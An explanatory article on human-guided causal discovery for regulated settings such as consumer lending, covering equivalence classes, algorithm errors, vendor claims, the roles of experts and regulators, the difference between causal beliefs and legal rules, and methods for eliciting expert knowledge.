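# Human-guided causal discovery and expert alignment with model decisions in regulated settings

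## Why causal discovery needs human knowledge

Human-guided causal discovery combines data with the knowledge of people who work in a domain, such as consumer lending or patient care, to work out what causes what in it. It produces a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and no path of arrows returns to its start. Its advocates recommend it especially for regulated industries. A bank that uses a predictive model to help decline loan applications has to justify the model to its executives and its regulator, and a model that uses any pattern it finds in past data is hard to justify. The advocates argue that everyone involved could agree on how the model should reach its decisions if they first agreed on a causal graph of the domain.

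Causal discovery needs human knowledge for two reasons. First, firms and hospitals mostly collect data by recording what happens rather than by running experiments, and such data often fit several causal graphs equally well. Second, the software's statistical tests make mistakes on limited samples, so the resulting graph can contradict facts that anyone in the business knows.

### Causal graphs and conditional independence

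Suppose a card lender holds three facts about each borrower: income (I), card utilisation (U), which is the share of the credit limit in use, and default (D), which is failure to repay. The graph I→U→D means that income affects utilisation and utilisation affects default. Statisticians call such a diagram a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. As Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020) point out in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders in applied health*, someone who draws an arrow claims that an effect exists and which way it runs, but not whether it is positive or negative, large or small. They regard a missing arrow as the stronger assumption. I→U→D has no arrow straight from income to default, so whoever draws it assumes that income affects default only through utilisation. A credit officer might well dispute that assumption, but it keeps the example small.

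Causal discovery means inferring a graph of this kind, or a set of candidate graphs, from data and stated assumptions. One large family of methods works from conditional independence. Two variables are independent if knowing one is no help in predicting the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if the same holds among cases that share a value of the third. For the lender, income and default are independent given utilisation when

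P(I, D | U) = P(I | U) × P(D | U).

Some invented figures for 1,000 borrowers show what this looks like.

| Group | Borrowers | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, high utilisation | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| High income, high utilisation | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Low income, low utilisation | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| High income, low utilisation | 400 | 20 | 5% |

Across the whole loan book, 70 of 500 low-income borrowers default (14%), compared with 40 of the 500 other borrowers (8%). Among borrowers with the same utilisation, the two groups default at the same rate, so income adds nothing to the prediction once the lender knows utilisation.

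### Three graphs that fit the same data

Three graphs explain this pattern. In I→U→D, low income pushes utilisation up, high utilisation leads to default, and holding utilisation fixed removes the association between income and default. In I←U→D, high utilisation leads to both low income and default, perhaps because heavy card debt turns up in employers' background checks and keeps people out of better-paid jobs. In I←U←D, a borrower defaults on some loan, the lender cuts the card limit, and utilisation jumps, which then hurts the borrower's job prospects in the same way. Some of these explanations are more believable than others, but we can't tell from the table which is right.

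The algebra shows why. Each graph gives a recipe for generating the data, starting from the variable with no causes and working along the arrows:

- I→U→D: P(I) × P(U | I) × P(D | U)
- I←U→D: P(U) × P(I | U) × P(D | U)
- I←U←D: P(D) × P(U | D) × P(I | U)

By the definition of conditional probability, all three products equal P(I, U) × P(U, D) / P(U). For example, each gives 60 defaulters with low income and high utilisation among the 1,000 borrowers. In the first, half of the borrowers have low income, 60% of those have high utilisation, and 20% of those default. In the second, 40% of the borrowers have high utilisation, 75% of those have low income, and 20% of those default. In the third, 110 borrowers default, 80 of those have high utilisation, and 75% of those 80 have low income.

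Graphs that imply the same conditional independences form an equivalence class. Bang, Witte and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure*, use the same trio with the letters A, B and C, and note that methods of this kind cannot identify some causal directions even from "infinite data". With data on a million more borrowers, we could estimate the percentages in the table to several decimal places, but all three recipes would reproduce the new percentages just as exactly.

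Data do exclude some arrangements. If income and default both affected utilisation (I→U←D), they would be independent across the whole loan book and would normally become dependent within a utilisation group. The table shows the opposite. Statisticians call the middle variable in such an arrangement a collider. Because colliders produce this distinctive pattern, discovery algorithms can orient some arrows without human help.

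A lender that only wanted to predict default could live with the ambiguity. One that wanted to change the default rate could not:

| Graph | Default rate if every borrower had high income | Default rate if every borrower had low utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| I→U→D | 8% | 5% |
| I←U→D | 11% | 5% |
| I←U←D | 11% | 11% |

The default rate is now 11%. A programme to lower utilisation would more than halve it under two of the three graphs and would not change it under the third.

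The lender has ways to resolve this ambiguity without a domain expert. It could raise card limits for a random selection of borrowers and track defaults, which would provide experimental rather than observational data. Some algorithms also use asymmetries between cause and effect, such as whether the errors of a fitted equation are independent of its inputs, as *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* (Zhu, Tay and Zhang, 2026) explains. These algorithms can sometimes choose within an equivalence class, but they require further assumptions about the form of the equations.

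The easiest way to choose between the graphs is often to ask someone who knows the data. A credit officer who knows that the default field records events in the twelve months after the utilisation reading can rule out I←U←D, since the future cannot cause the past, which leaves two graphs. If the officer adds that the lender recorded income at application, before the customer had the card, only I→U→D remains.

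The analysis so far also assumes that the dataset contains every common cause of its variables, a condition called causal sufficiency. If an unrecorded illness both lowers income and raises card spending, income and utilisation will be correlated even if neither causes the other. Nobody can tell from the three columns in the lender's table whether this has happened, so someone who knows borrowers has to judge whether it is likely.

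### Errors in limited samples

The percentages so far have been exact. In practice, algorithms work from samples and use statistical tests to decide whether two variables are independent, and these tests are sometimes wrong.

The PC algorithm, a standard method that Bang and colleagues extend, begins with a line between every pair of variables. It removes a line when it finds a set of other variables, possibly an empty set, given which the pair tests as independent. Then it looks for colliders and orients what it can. Now give it 200 borrowers instead of 1,000, in exactly the proportions of the table. Fourteen of 100 low-income borrowers default, against eight of 100 high-income ones. A chi-squared test, the usual test for tables of counts, puts the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance at about 18%, well above the customary 5% threshold. The algorithm therefore treats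 income and default as independent and deletes the line between them without having looked at utilisation. Standard implementations take that as the mark of a collider and return I→U←D. According to this graph, default drives utilisation and income has no bearing on default at all. Any credit officer would reject it. With the full 1,000 borrowers the same test gives about 0.2%, and the error disappears. (A more cautious variant that Bang and colleagues describe would list the three variables as ambiguous, which is safer and also less informative.)

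With more variables, early mistakes propagate because each deletion changes which tests the algorithm runs next. Bang and colleagues add that the output of the basic version can depend on the order in which the software visits the variables. That output may not correspond to a valid equivalence class. The number of possible graphs adds to the difficulty, since three variables allow 25 acyclic graphs and ten allow more than four quintillion. Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues (2025) report in *From Guess2Graph* that discovery on real data often yields unstable or inaccurate graphs that contradict established domain knowledge. Ankan and Textor (2025) write in *Expert-In-The-Loop Causal Discovery* that such contradictions are a main reason the algorithms remain hard to use, and that many researchers draw their graphs by hand instead.

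Health researchers often draw causal graphs by hand. Tennant and colleagues examined 234 articles from 1999 to 2017 that reported using causal graphs, which they describe as based on expert knowledge, theory and plausible assumptions. The graphs available for inspection had 12 variables and 29 arrows on average. None of the articles reported checking its graph against its data. The sample leans towards users of DAGitty, a program for drawing graphs, so it probably overstates how common hand drawing is. Still, Bang and colleagues also report that discovery algorithms are rarely used on biomedical data outside genetics.

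Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery in Observational Medical Research*, searched six databases up to May 2025 and found 72 medical studies that applied a discovery algorithm, 46 of them published since the start of 2023. Of the 72 studies, 32 reported unmeasured common causes as a limitation and 21 reported sample size. Only one study aimed to develop a tool for clinical decisions.

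Still, a hand-drawn graph is not a safe standard. In *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, Deng and Du (2026) examined 72 graphs from studies in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*. For 50 of them, the published study specified no evidence for the arrows, and only 11 were reported to have involved experts. Some of the others may have had expert input that nobody wrote down, but a reader cannot tell. Experts also disagree. Bang and colleagues cite a project on depression in early old age where different experts' graphs and an algorithm's output differed considerably. The experts afterwards found several of the algorithm's arrows plausible, which is a fair argument for combining the two sources, since the algorithm had picked up something the experts had left out.

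Expertise also matters before any causal arrow is in dispute. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) cites a case study in which Gururaghavendran and Murray found that algorithms performed comparably to expert knowledge. They still advise novices against using the tools alone, because someone has to choose the algorithm, set its parameters and judge whether its assumptions hold.

### The causaLens workflow

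Adding human knowledge to causal discovery goes by several names. *CausalSteward* (2026) uses "human-in-the-loop", Ankan and Textor use "expert-in-the-loop", and *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) uses "expert-guided". "Human-guided causal discovery" is used mainly by causaLens, a London software company. It gave a webinar called *Human-Guided Causal Discovery* (2022) and recommends the technique for process engineering in a flyer hosted by Microsoft. In a 2024 brochure, the company lists the technique as a feature of decisionOS, its software for business decisions, and says that decisionOS "uniquely" supports it.

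The technique is older than the product. In *Domain Knowledge in A\*-Based Causal Discovery*, Kleinegesse, Lawrence and Chockler (2022), all affiliated with causaLens, trace the use of known and forbidden arrows in discovery algorithms to 1995 and the use of ordered groups of variables to 1998. The company offers a packaged workflow, which its product page, *Human-Guided Causal Discovery*, sets out in four steps.

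1. **Collect knowledge.** Domain experts, meaning people who know the subject, use a graphical interface to say which groups of variables can drive which others. They also enter particular causal relationships that they know to exist and prohibit those they consider impossible. In the lending example, a credit officer would place default last and perhaps forbid an arrow from utilisation to income.
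2. **Constrain the algorithm.** The data scientist runs a discovery algorithm that searches only among graphs compatible with those entries.
3. **Add language-model suggestions.** A language model proposes directions for arrows, with explanations, as a starting point for the practitioner.
4. **Validate together.** Business stakeholders, domain experts and data scientists go over the result and settle the final graph.

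causaLens' white paper *How to Connect Business Teams and Data Scientists* describes a looser back-and-forth between user and software, using customer retention as its example. A business user picks the target, the probability that a customer renews, and drags arrows between candidate causes to make a "napkin model". Algorithms then test the sketch against data. The user reviews any relationships the software could not resolve and accepts or declines its suggestions.

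On its product page, causaLens claims that the process produces more accurate graphs, makes it feasible to discover larger ones and takes less time. The company also says that data scientists, executives and regulators can "align on the fundamental mechanics of a model's decision making process", and that experts who take part come to trust the model because they have learned how it will decide. In its white paper, causaLens estimates that development goes ten times faster and that governance reviews of model risk, the internal checks a model has to pass before a firm relies on it, speed up by a similar factor.

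causaLens published no method for the tenfold estimate. The white paper introduces it with "we estimate" and gives no sample of projects, no baseline and no definition of where development starts and stops. Of the twelve research items on a later company page, causaLens' *Causal Reasoning Lab*, none has a title or description that suggests a measurement of development time or of governance reviews. The same page promises "insights 10x faster" from the AI agents that the company now sells, again without a source. An internal study may exist, since causaLens' *An overview of the methodologies of causal discovery* (2022) states that much of the firm's original research is proprietary and undisclosed. Until someone publishes one, the figure is a vendor's estimate and carries little weight.

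Some of the other claims have better support. Kleinegesse and colleagues tested known arrows, forbidden arrows and ordered groups on synthetic and real data, and found that even small amounts of such knowledge greatly sped up their algorithm and improved its results. However, they measured only computing and the recovery of graphs, and the computing time saved is a small part of a project that also includes meetings, data cleaning and sign-off. They also assumed that everything the experts supplied was correct, which a bank or a hospital would want to check.

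### Accuracy, fidelity and accountability

The promise that experts, executives and regulators can agree on how a model decides runs together three questions that need different evidence.

Whether human input makes the graph more accurate depends on how often people are right, how the algorithm handles their errors, and whether anyone checks their statements against the data. Researchers can study this in simulations, where they generate the data and therefore know the true graph.

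Even a perfect graph does not guarantee that the predictive model follows it. The dependences that the trained model actually uses form the model's own graph, which can differ from the agreed graph that the participants finally accept. Suppose the lender's team agrees on I→U→D but records utilisation only once a month, which measures it roughly. Income then carries some extra information about true utilisation, and a model trained to predict default will use income directly, although the agreed graph has no arrow from income to default. Researchers also depart from graphs they draw themselves. Deng and Du found that in 39 of 72 cases the variables that a study adjusted for did not match those required by its graph. So someone has to test whether the model follows the agreed graph, or build the model so that it must.

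The World Economic Forum's *What is 'Causal AI' and why will it become increasingly important?* (2023) credits the human-guided approach with providing "accountability, governance, contestability and redress", where contestability is a person's ability to dispute a model's output or reasoning and have it corrected. Its discussion of the approach offers no evidence for this. An executive who helped to draw a graph may sign off on the model more readily, as causaLens predicts, and still be unable to say what it will do with an unusual applicant. Experiments with human subjects are needed to establish whether graphs improve understanding. Whether graphs make anyone answerable depends on who has the standing to object to the model and get it changed, and rejected loan applicants had no part in drawing the graph.

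## What data scientists, executives and regulators can contribute

A credit officer, a bank executive and a regulator may all know something useful about why borrowers default, but their knowledge and their stakes in the answer differ. Some of what they want to contribute is a demand on the bank rather than knowledge about the causes of default. For example, an executive may want fewer defaults, and a regulator may want the bank to ignore where applicants live. Both demands are reasonable, but writing them into the causal graph makes the graph wrong.

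### Forms of causal knowledge

A causal prior is any causal knowledge that people supply before or during discovery. It can take at least seven forms.

| Form | Example from card lending |
|---|---|
| Time order | Customers state their income before the bank issues the card, so card utilisation cannot have caused that figure. |
| Tier | Age and education come first, income and existing debts second, utilisation and missed payments third. No later group affects an earlier one. |
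| Forbidden arrow | The picture on the card has no direct effect on default. |
| Required arrow | The credit limit directly affects utilisation, by definition. |
| Ancestral relation | Losing a job leads to default, by whatever route. |
| Sign or size of an effect | A higher interest rate raises the default rate. |
| Missing variable | Divorce lowers household income and raises card spending, and the bank has no record of it. |

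Some forms of expert knowledge are stronger claims than others. Tiers fix the direction of any arrow between two groups of variables but not whether there is one, as *Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information* (2025) makes explicit. A required arrow fixes both. People are often surest of ancestral relations, in which one variable affects another directly or indirectly. A debt collector who has watched hundreds of customers lose their jobs and then default can be confident that job loss leads to default without knowing the steps in between. These relations are hard for software to use, because many algorithms score a graph one variable at a time and cannot check an indirect route that way. *The impact of prior knowledge on causal structure learning* (Constantinou, Guo and Kitson, 2021) cites an algorithm that scales to thousands of variables without ancestral relations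 but only to about 50 with them.

Enforcing a time order requires ruling out indirect effects as well as direct ones. Suppose the credit officer says that income comes before default and doesn't mention utilisation. Software that only rules out an arrow from default to income will still accept a graph in which default affects utilisation and utilisation affects income. Constantinou and colleagues ran into this problem and extended their time-order option to rule out indirect routes too.

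*Integrating Background Knowledge for Scalable Causal Discovery* (Schubert, Aslanidis and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a correct statement that two variables have no direct link can do harm. In one example, income affects utilisation, which affects default (I→U→D), and the officer correctly says that income and default have no direct link. Two popular packages, pcalg and causal-learn, immediately delete the line between income and default and skip the test that would have shown they are independent given utilisation. The packages then treat the two as independent across the whole loan book and return the collider I→U←D. This graph is wrong even though the officer was right and the remaining tests made no mistakes. Schubert and colleagues avoid the error by postponing the test instead of skipping it.

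Constantinou and colleagues implemented ten ways of entering knowledge, but none is for the sign or size of an effect, or for a missing variable. An arrow doesn't show whether an effect is positive or negative, so a belief about sign is more useful for checking the model afterwards. In *CausalOps*, a framework for building and maintaining causal models in industry, Maier, Schlattl and colleagues (2023) suggest automatically testing a model of an emergency braking system against the belief that intense rain makes crashes more likely. If a variable is missing, somebody usually has to collect more data. Where that is impossible, some algorithms allow for unrecorded common causes, and *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables* (2025) combines these algorithms with tiers.

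### Who is placed to know what

CausalOps defines eight roles. Domain experts supply knowledge in sessions that a moderator runs. A knowledge engineer builds a causal model from this knowledge, a data engineer prepares the data, and a developer turns the model into working software. Stakeholders set the requirements, a project manager organises the work, and users operate the software. One person can hold several roles, and a bank's data scientist may well be knowledge engineer, data engineer and developer.

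Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object to sorting people by role, because a role mixes up what people know with what they need. They instead classify knowledge as formal (learned from textbooks), instrumental (learned by using tools) or personal (learned from lived experience), and by whether it concerns machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider social setting. Their framework is meant for designing explanations of models, not for drawing causal graphs. Separating knowledge from needs still helps here, because what people want from a model may distort what they say about the world.

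Data scientists know how the bank produced its data. They can point out that the system calculates one field from another, which justifies requiring an arrow between them, or that it overwrites income whenever a customer updates it, which invalidates an apparent time order. They usually know less about why people stop paying. They also want to finish the project, and forbidding an arrow is a quick way to remove an embarrassing result. Suresh and colleagues note that developers typically face no direct consequences from a model's errors.

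Credit officers and debt collectors are the natural source of required and forbidden arrows, ancestral relations and signs, but they have seen only a selected group of people. An officer finds out how approved borrowers did, but hardly ever how rejected applicants would have done. Someone who has spent twenty years turning down applicants with short job histories has little evidence that short job histories cause default, and some reason to defend that belief. Asking people from different parts of the business helps. For the braking system, Maier and colleagues call on sensor specialists, motion-planning engineers and physicists, who might add variables such as rain and fog.

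Executives know about decisions that were not recorded in the dataset, and they can date them. If the bank cut credit limits in March or ran a campaign aimed at students, that is a missing variable, and it may explain a pattern that others could not. Executives are less reliable on individual arrows, because they have targets to meet and past announcements to defend. An executive who has spent two years on a budgeting app will tend to see an arrow from the app to default.

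An independent validator reviews a model without having built it. Validators know how earlier models failed, so they can suggest missing variables and question missing arrows. CausalOps has no such role, and the knowledge engineers and developers who build the model also run its technical tests. US bank supervisors expect effective challenge, meaning critical review by objective experts with the standing to change a model. A validator who helped to draw the graph would struggle to provide that. Validators have a reason to be lenient because the bank pays them, but they also have a reason to be strict because they are more likely to be blamed for passing a bad model than for delaying a good one.

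CausalOps has no role for the people affected by a model's decisions, either. Borrowers know whether their debts came before or after they lost income, which the lender couldn't tell from its table. They also know about late benefit payments and sick relatives. Suresh and colleagues argue that an explanation of a loan model is incomplete if it leaves out social history such as redlining, the practice of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods, often because of the race of the people living there. A causal graph that leaves out this history is incomplete too. But applicants want the loan, the ones who come forward are not a random sample, and one person's history can show that a causal route exists but not that it is common.

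### Beliefs about the world and rules for decisions

Someone can consistently believe that postcode affects default and that postcode must not affect the decision. The first is a causal belief that evidence can count against, while the second is a rule that a bank can obey or break but loan data cannot refute.

Credit law has many rules that apply whether or not the corresponding belief about borrowers is true. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* lets lenders use age in a statistically sound scoring system but forbids them to count it against applicants aged 62 or over. This restricts the sign of an effect in the model, whatever the sign is among real borrowers. Lenders also may not assume that some category of people will have children and lose income as a result, even if that is true on average for some categories.

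Under the EU's new consumer credit directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, insurers may not use a cancer diagnosis for a policy linked to a loan once a set period has passed. Each member state chooses the period, up to 15 years after treatment ends, according to the European Parliament's *Consumer credits* (2023). When the period runs out, the insurer must stop using the diagnosis even though the survivor's health hasn't changed that day.

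In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) formally separate beliefs from rules. Their causal graph shows three routes that can connect a protected attribute such as race to a prediction: directly, through things it affects such as education, or through background factors associated with it. A separate list gives each route a one if the decision may use it and a zero if not. The same graph is therefore compatible with eight lists, and Plečko and Bareinboim write that social consensus and legal requirements usually fix the choice. This approach requires somebody to state the value judgement openly, an advantage that *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) also notes.

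The beliefs remain open to dispute. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a variable that the protected attribute does not affect. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a hypothetical university and assumes that race does affect which high school a student attends, which is hard to reconcile with race not affecting where people live. A bank and its regulator could disagree about whether to draw an arrow from race to zip code and still agree on what the decision may use.

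### Why a prohibition is not a missing arrow

Suppose a regulator bans the use of postcode, and the bank's team complies by forbidding any arrow from postcode to default in its causal graph. More invented figures for the same 1,000 borrowers, with income left out, show the problem.

| | North | South | Both areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| High utilisation | 66 of 300 default (22%) | 14 of 100 default (14%) | 80 of 400 default (20%) |
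| Low utilisation | 18 of 200 default (9%) | 12 of 400 default (3%) | 30 of 600 default (5%) |

Suppose that living in the north raises both utilisation and default, perhaps because jobs there are less secure, and that there are no other common causes. Because the team has forbidden the arrow from postcode to default, it reads the effect of utilisation off the right-hand column and concludes that lowering everyone's utilisation would cut the default rate from 11% to 5%. This credits utilisation with some of the effect of postcode. The rate would fall to 6%, the average of 9% and 3%, because half of the borrowers live in each area.

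The forbidden arrow doesn't achieve what the regulator wanted either. A model without postcode predicts 20% for applicants with high utilisation, and the figure is that high partly because three-quarters of such borrowers live in the north. Southern applicants with high utilisation pay for it. In insurance, the corresponding price is called the unawareness price, and *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) classes the result as proxy discrimination. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes a remedy: estimate the risk with the protected variable included, then average over that variable with the same weights for everyone. For the lender, with P for postcode, this means

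adjusted risk given U = Σ P(D | U, P) × P(P), summed over the two areas,

which comes to 18% for high utilisation and 6% for low. The calculation depends on the arrow that the team deleted. (Whether the law demands such a correction is a separate matter. The CFPB rule covers neutral-looking criteria only if a lender designs or applies them as proxies with the intention of favouring or disfavouring a protected group.)

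An executive's target, such as "default below 8%", is a desired value for a variable, so an arrow between causes and effects can't express it. Everitt and colleagues use a type of diagram that can represent both targets and prohibitions. Structure nodes describe the world, decision nodes represent choices, and utility nodes represent what the decision-maker wants. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows, so a target cannot cause anything. An arrow into a decision shows only what information is available when someone makes it. At a hypothetical university, a model predicts applicants' grades, and race affects which high school applicants attend, which affects their education and therefore their grades. If the university withholds the high school from the model, the model no longer has any incentive to respond to race, although the arrows linking race, school and grades remain the same.

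Software can blur this distinction. In one option that Constantinou and colleagues built, the user labels some variables as decisions, and every decision must have at least one effect. If the algorithm finds no effect of the executive's budgeting app, the software adds the arrow from the app that worsens the fit least. Another option makes the algorithm more likely to find causes for any variable the user cares about, and its designers say it isn't necessarily meant to improve accuracy. Such options may be useful for exploring, but an executive who sees an arrow from the app to default in the final graph will take it for a finding.

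Rules and targets may still have affected past decisions. If the bank obeyed a ban on using postcode in its earlier lending decisions, postcode had no direct effect on those approvals, and a compliance officer can enter that as a belief. If a sales target led branch staff to approve applications with little scrutiny, the target was a cause of those approvals and should be a variable in the graph.

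### What a regulator can supply

Suresh and colleagues count regulators among the people with formal knowledge of a subject. In Maier and colleagues' account, stakeholders, who may include authorities and governments, provide context and requirements, and engineers handle the causal relations. That division seems right for banks too. A regulator knows the legal limits better than anyone in the bank and can press for new ones. The EDPS (2021), the EU's data protection supervisor, asked legislators to specify which categories of data lenders may use to assess creditworthiness and to ban sensitive ones, such as health data. The directive now excludes the sensitive categories.

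Regulators can ask questions such as what happens to a prediction when an applicant's postcode changes and everything else stays the same. Because they see many lenders, they may also know of a missing variable that has caused problems for several of them. A bank can then look for that variable in its own data. Regulators are biased towards caution, since the public blames them more readily for bank failures than for loans that were never made. A regulator who helped to draw the causal graph would also find it awkward to criticise it later.

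causaLens promises agreement with regulators but doesn't list them among the people who decide the final graph. There seems to be no documented case of a regulator co-writing a causal graph with a firm it supervises. It may have happened, since much supervisory work is confidential, but a bank should expect its regulator to read the finished graph and ask difficult questions about it.

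## How to ask people for causal knowledge

A regulator who reads a bank's causal graph may ask why it has no arrow from income to default. To answer, the bank needs a record of who left the arrow out and why. Elicitation is a planned procedure for getting causal knowledge from people and recording it. Typically, the organisers define the variables, train the participants, ask their questions, record the participants' reasons and confidence, show them what their answers imply, and let them revise those answers. The wording of the questions matters a great deal, because an expert can answer them all truthfully and still produce a wrong graph.

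### The steps of an elicitation

Experts need to agree on what each variable means before they discuss its causes and effects. If one credit officer takes "income" to mean the figure on the application form and another takes it to mean what the customer earns today, they can disagree about whether default affects income and both be right. *BARD* (Nicholson, Korb et al., 2020) describes a web platform on which people with little training build causal graphs in groups. Participants begin with the variables they want to explain, such as default, then add causes and effects and list the values each variable can take. The paper recommends starting with a few variables around the target and adding a few more at a time.

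Officers may also insist that utilisation and missed payments affect each other, which would put a loop in the graph. The standard solution is to give each variable a date (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026, *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*). Utilisation in March then affects missed payments in April, which affect utilisation in May.

Participants then have to learn what an arrow in a causal graph means. BARD comes with about four hours of online lessons, in units of 2 to 15 minutes. After the training, participants answer alone, before they see anyone else's answers, because a junior debt collector is unlikely to contradict the head of risk.

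People should give a reason with each answer. Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, argue that people's reasoning gives the rest of a group the best clue to the truth, so organisers should collect it in detail and pass it on. Colleagues can weigh a reason such as "I have seen dozens of customers max out their cards after losing overtime", but not a statement of confidence such as "I'm fairly sure".

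The record should also include how confident the expert is, though people find this hard to express. *Co-Developing Causal Graphs with Domain Experts Guided by Weighted FDR-Adjusted p-values* (Kling, 2024) uses a score from 0 (a causal relation is impossible) to 3 (it is known). BARD accepts either percentages or phrases with fixed meanings, such as "very likely" for 80% to 95%. *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2025) treats each answer only as the option the expert finds most likely.

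The organisers then show participants what their answers imply. In BARD's training example, a swimmer called Sam tests positive for a banned drug. One swimmer in a hundred cheats, and the test has known error rates. The software calculates a 32% probability that Sam cheated after one positive sample and 96% after a second. When her doctor confirms that she was taking a medicine that can trigger the test, the probability drops to 49%. A participant who finds one of these figures absurd can look for the mistake.

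This also works without numbers. The graph I→U→D implies that a pay rise affects a borrower's risk of default only if it changes their card utilisation. If a credit officer finds that hard to believe, the graph is probably missing an arrow or a variable.

Finally, participants revise. According to Nicholson and colleagues, most changes in studies of this kind come in the second round, and few studies go beyond two or three.

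### Why a truthful yes can give a false arrow

Suppose income affects default only through credit utilisation, so the true graph is income → utilisation → default. An analyst asks the credit officer about each pair of variables in turn. The officer correctly says that income affects utilisation and that utilisation affects default. Asked whether income affects default, the officer thinks of customers on low incomes who ran up their cards and then stopped paying, and correctly says yes again. The analyst draws an arrow for each answer, which wrongly adds a direct arrow from income to default.

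Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Order*, prove that this happens even with a perfect expert, by which they mean someone who knows the whole true graph. An analyst asks this expert whether X causes Y and may also name some other variables to take into account. The expert says yes if there is an arrow from X to Y, or if some indirect route from X to Y avoids all the variables that the analyst named. If the analyst names none, every indirect route earns a yes. The number of false arrows is then

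Σ (descendants − children), summed over all variables,

where a variable's descendants are everything it affects by any route and its children are what it affects directly. In I→U→D, income has two descendants and one child, utilisation has one of each, and default has neither. That makes one false arrow. In a chain of ten variables, the same perfect expert would produce nine true arrows and 36 false ones.

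The expert still gets the order of the variables right. A causal order lists every cause before its effects. Each arrow in the expert's graph runs from a variable to something it does affect, so no arrow runs backwards, and "income, utilisation, default" is a correct order for both the true graph and the expert's. Vashishtha and colleagues therefore propose asking experts for an order and using data to determine the arrows. They also show that judging an expert by the arrows alone is misleading, because with six variables, a graph with a correct order can differ from the true graph in as many as 14 places.

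The analyst could instead ask about direct effects: "Among customers with the same card utilisation, would a higher income still change the chance of default?" Here the officer should say no. This is a reasonable question with three variables, but with 12, the average in Tennant and colleagues' sample, the expert would have to hold ten other things fixed for each question. The answers can also become false when someone adds a variable. If income affects utilisation only through savings, adding savings to the graph makes the arrow from income to utilisation false, even though income still comes before utilisation.

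An expert who answers yes to the original question is saying that income affects default, directly or through other variables. This is an ancestral relation, and it is more informative than an order. Placing income before default in an order only rules out an effect of default on income, and an order also ranks variables that have nothing to do with each other. The bank should therefore record the yes as an ancestral relation, from which the order follows.

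### What an order is good for

The causal order of the variables is enough to estimate the size of an effect, provided that the data contain all common causes. The analyst compares cases that are alike on every variable that comes before the cause. In the earlier postcode example, a team that knew only the order "postcode, utilisation, default" would have compared borrowers within each area and correctly predicted a default rate of 6%, rather than 5%, if everyone had low utilisation. The team would not have needed to decide whether postcode affects default directly.

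An order of the variables can also help to find the arrows. In the lender's example, three graphs fit the table, and the credit officer's knowledge of dates left only I→U→D.

*Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) takes a slightly different view. It argues that questions about arrows can recover the entire graph from an expert who knows everything, while questions about order cope better with experts who are unsure or mistaken. The claim about arrows is compatible with the proof about perfect experts because Lin and colleagues assume that the expert answers about direct effects among a given set of variables, and a plain question about two variables doesn't ensure this. They give no experimental result to support their preference for order questions with fallible experts, only an argument.

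Vashishtha and colleagues designed a related method mainly for language models, but they also tested it on people. They asked respondents about three variables at a time and had them draw a graph without loops. Each pair of variables appears in several of these triplets, and a majority vote decides each arrow. The 15 participants had undergraduate training in science or engineering and no background in causal methods. Three participants worked on each graph with each type of question, and nobody saw the same graph twice.

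| Graph | Average errors, two variables at a time | Average errors, three at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 4.67 | 1.67 |
| Survey | 6.33 | 3.67 |
| Cancer | 4.33 | 3.67 |
| Asia (modified) | 11.67 | 11.33 |

An error here is a missing, extra or reversed arrow. Asking about two variables at a time also led to loops in two of the four graphs, while asking about three at a time led to none. However, when votes tied in the three-variable method, the researchers took the answer from the true graph as a stand-in for a real expert. This makes the method look better than it is, and with only three people per graph, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

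The researchers then gave the human orders to two discovery algorithms, PC and CaMML, and counted how many true arrows pointed the wrong way in the results. In the 16 comparisons reported for samples of 250 and 10,000 cases, the human order reduced the count in ten, made no difference in four and increased it in two. Both increases were for the modified Asia graph, where the participants had got some of the order wrong.

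Asking about variables in threes also takes longer than asking about pairs, because twelve variables make 66 pairs but 220 triples. Even 66 questions may be too many for a busy credit officer, and *Incorporating Expert Knowledge* describes asking about every arrow as infeasible for graphs of moderate size. Some methods, such as the one in *Causal Preference Elicitation*, calculate which question would be most informative to ask next. To get a causal order, it is simpler to have the officer lay out twelve cards, one per variable, from earliest cause to latest effect.

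### BARD and the Delphi method

When several people take part, organisers often use the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous judgements, see a summary of the others' judgements, and revise their own over several rounds. BARD, short for Bayesian ARgumentation via Delphi, applies this method to causal graphs. A US intelligence research agency funded it to help analysts reason about uncertain evidence.

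A BARD group works through six steps: exploring the problem, choosing variables, drawing arrows, entering probabilities, trying out scenarios and writing a report. At each step, participants must publish an attempt of their own before they can see anyone else's. They appear under pseudonyms, which they keep throughout so that others can follow their reasoning from one step to the next. They can't send each other private messages. A facilitator assembles the group's version from the individual ones and has the final say if the participants can't settle a disagreement themselves. (How best to pool conflicting answers is a subject of its own.)

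Unlike the classic method, BARD has no fixed rounds. Once participants have published their work, they see the others' work directly and can move on when they like. Nicholson and colleagues chose this because several rounds for each of six steps would take too long, and because people disliked waiting for each other. They accept that this may bring back some of the biases of ordinary group discussion.

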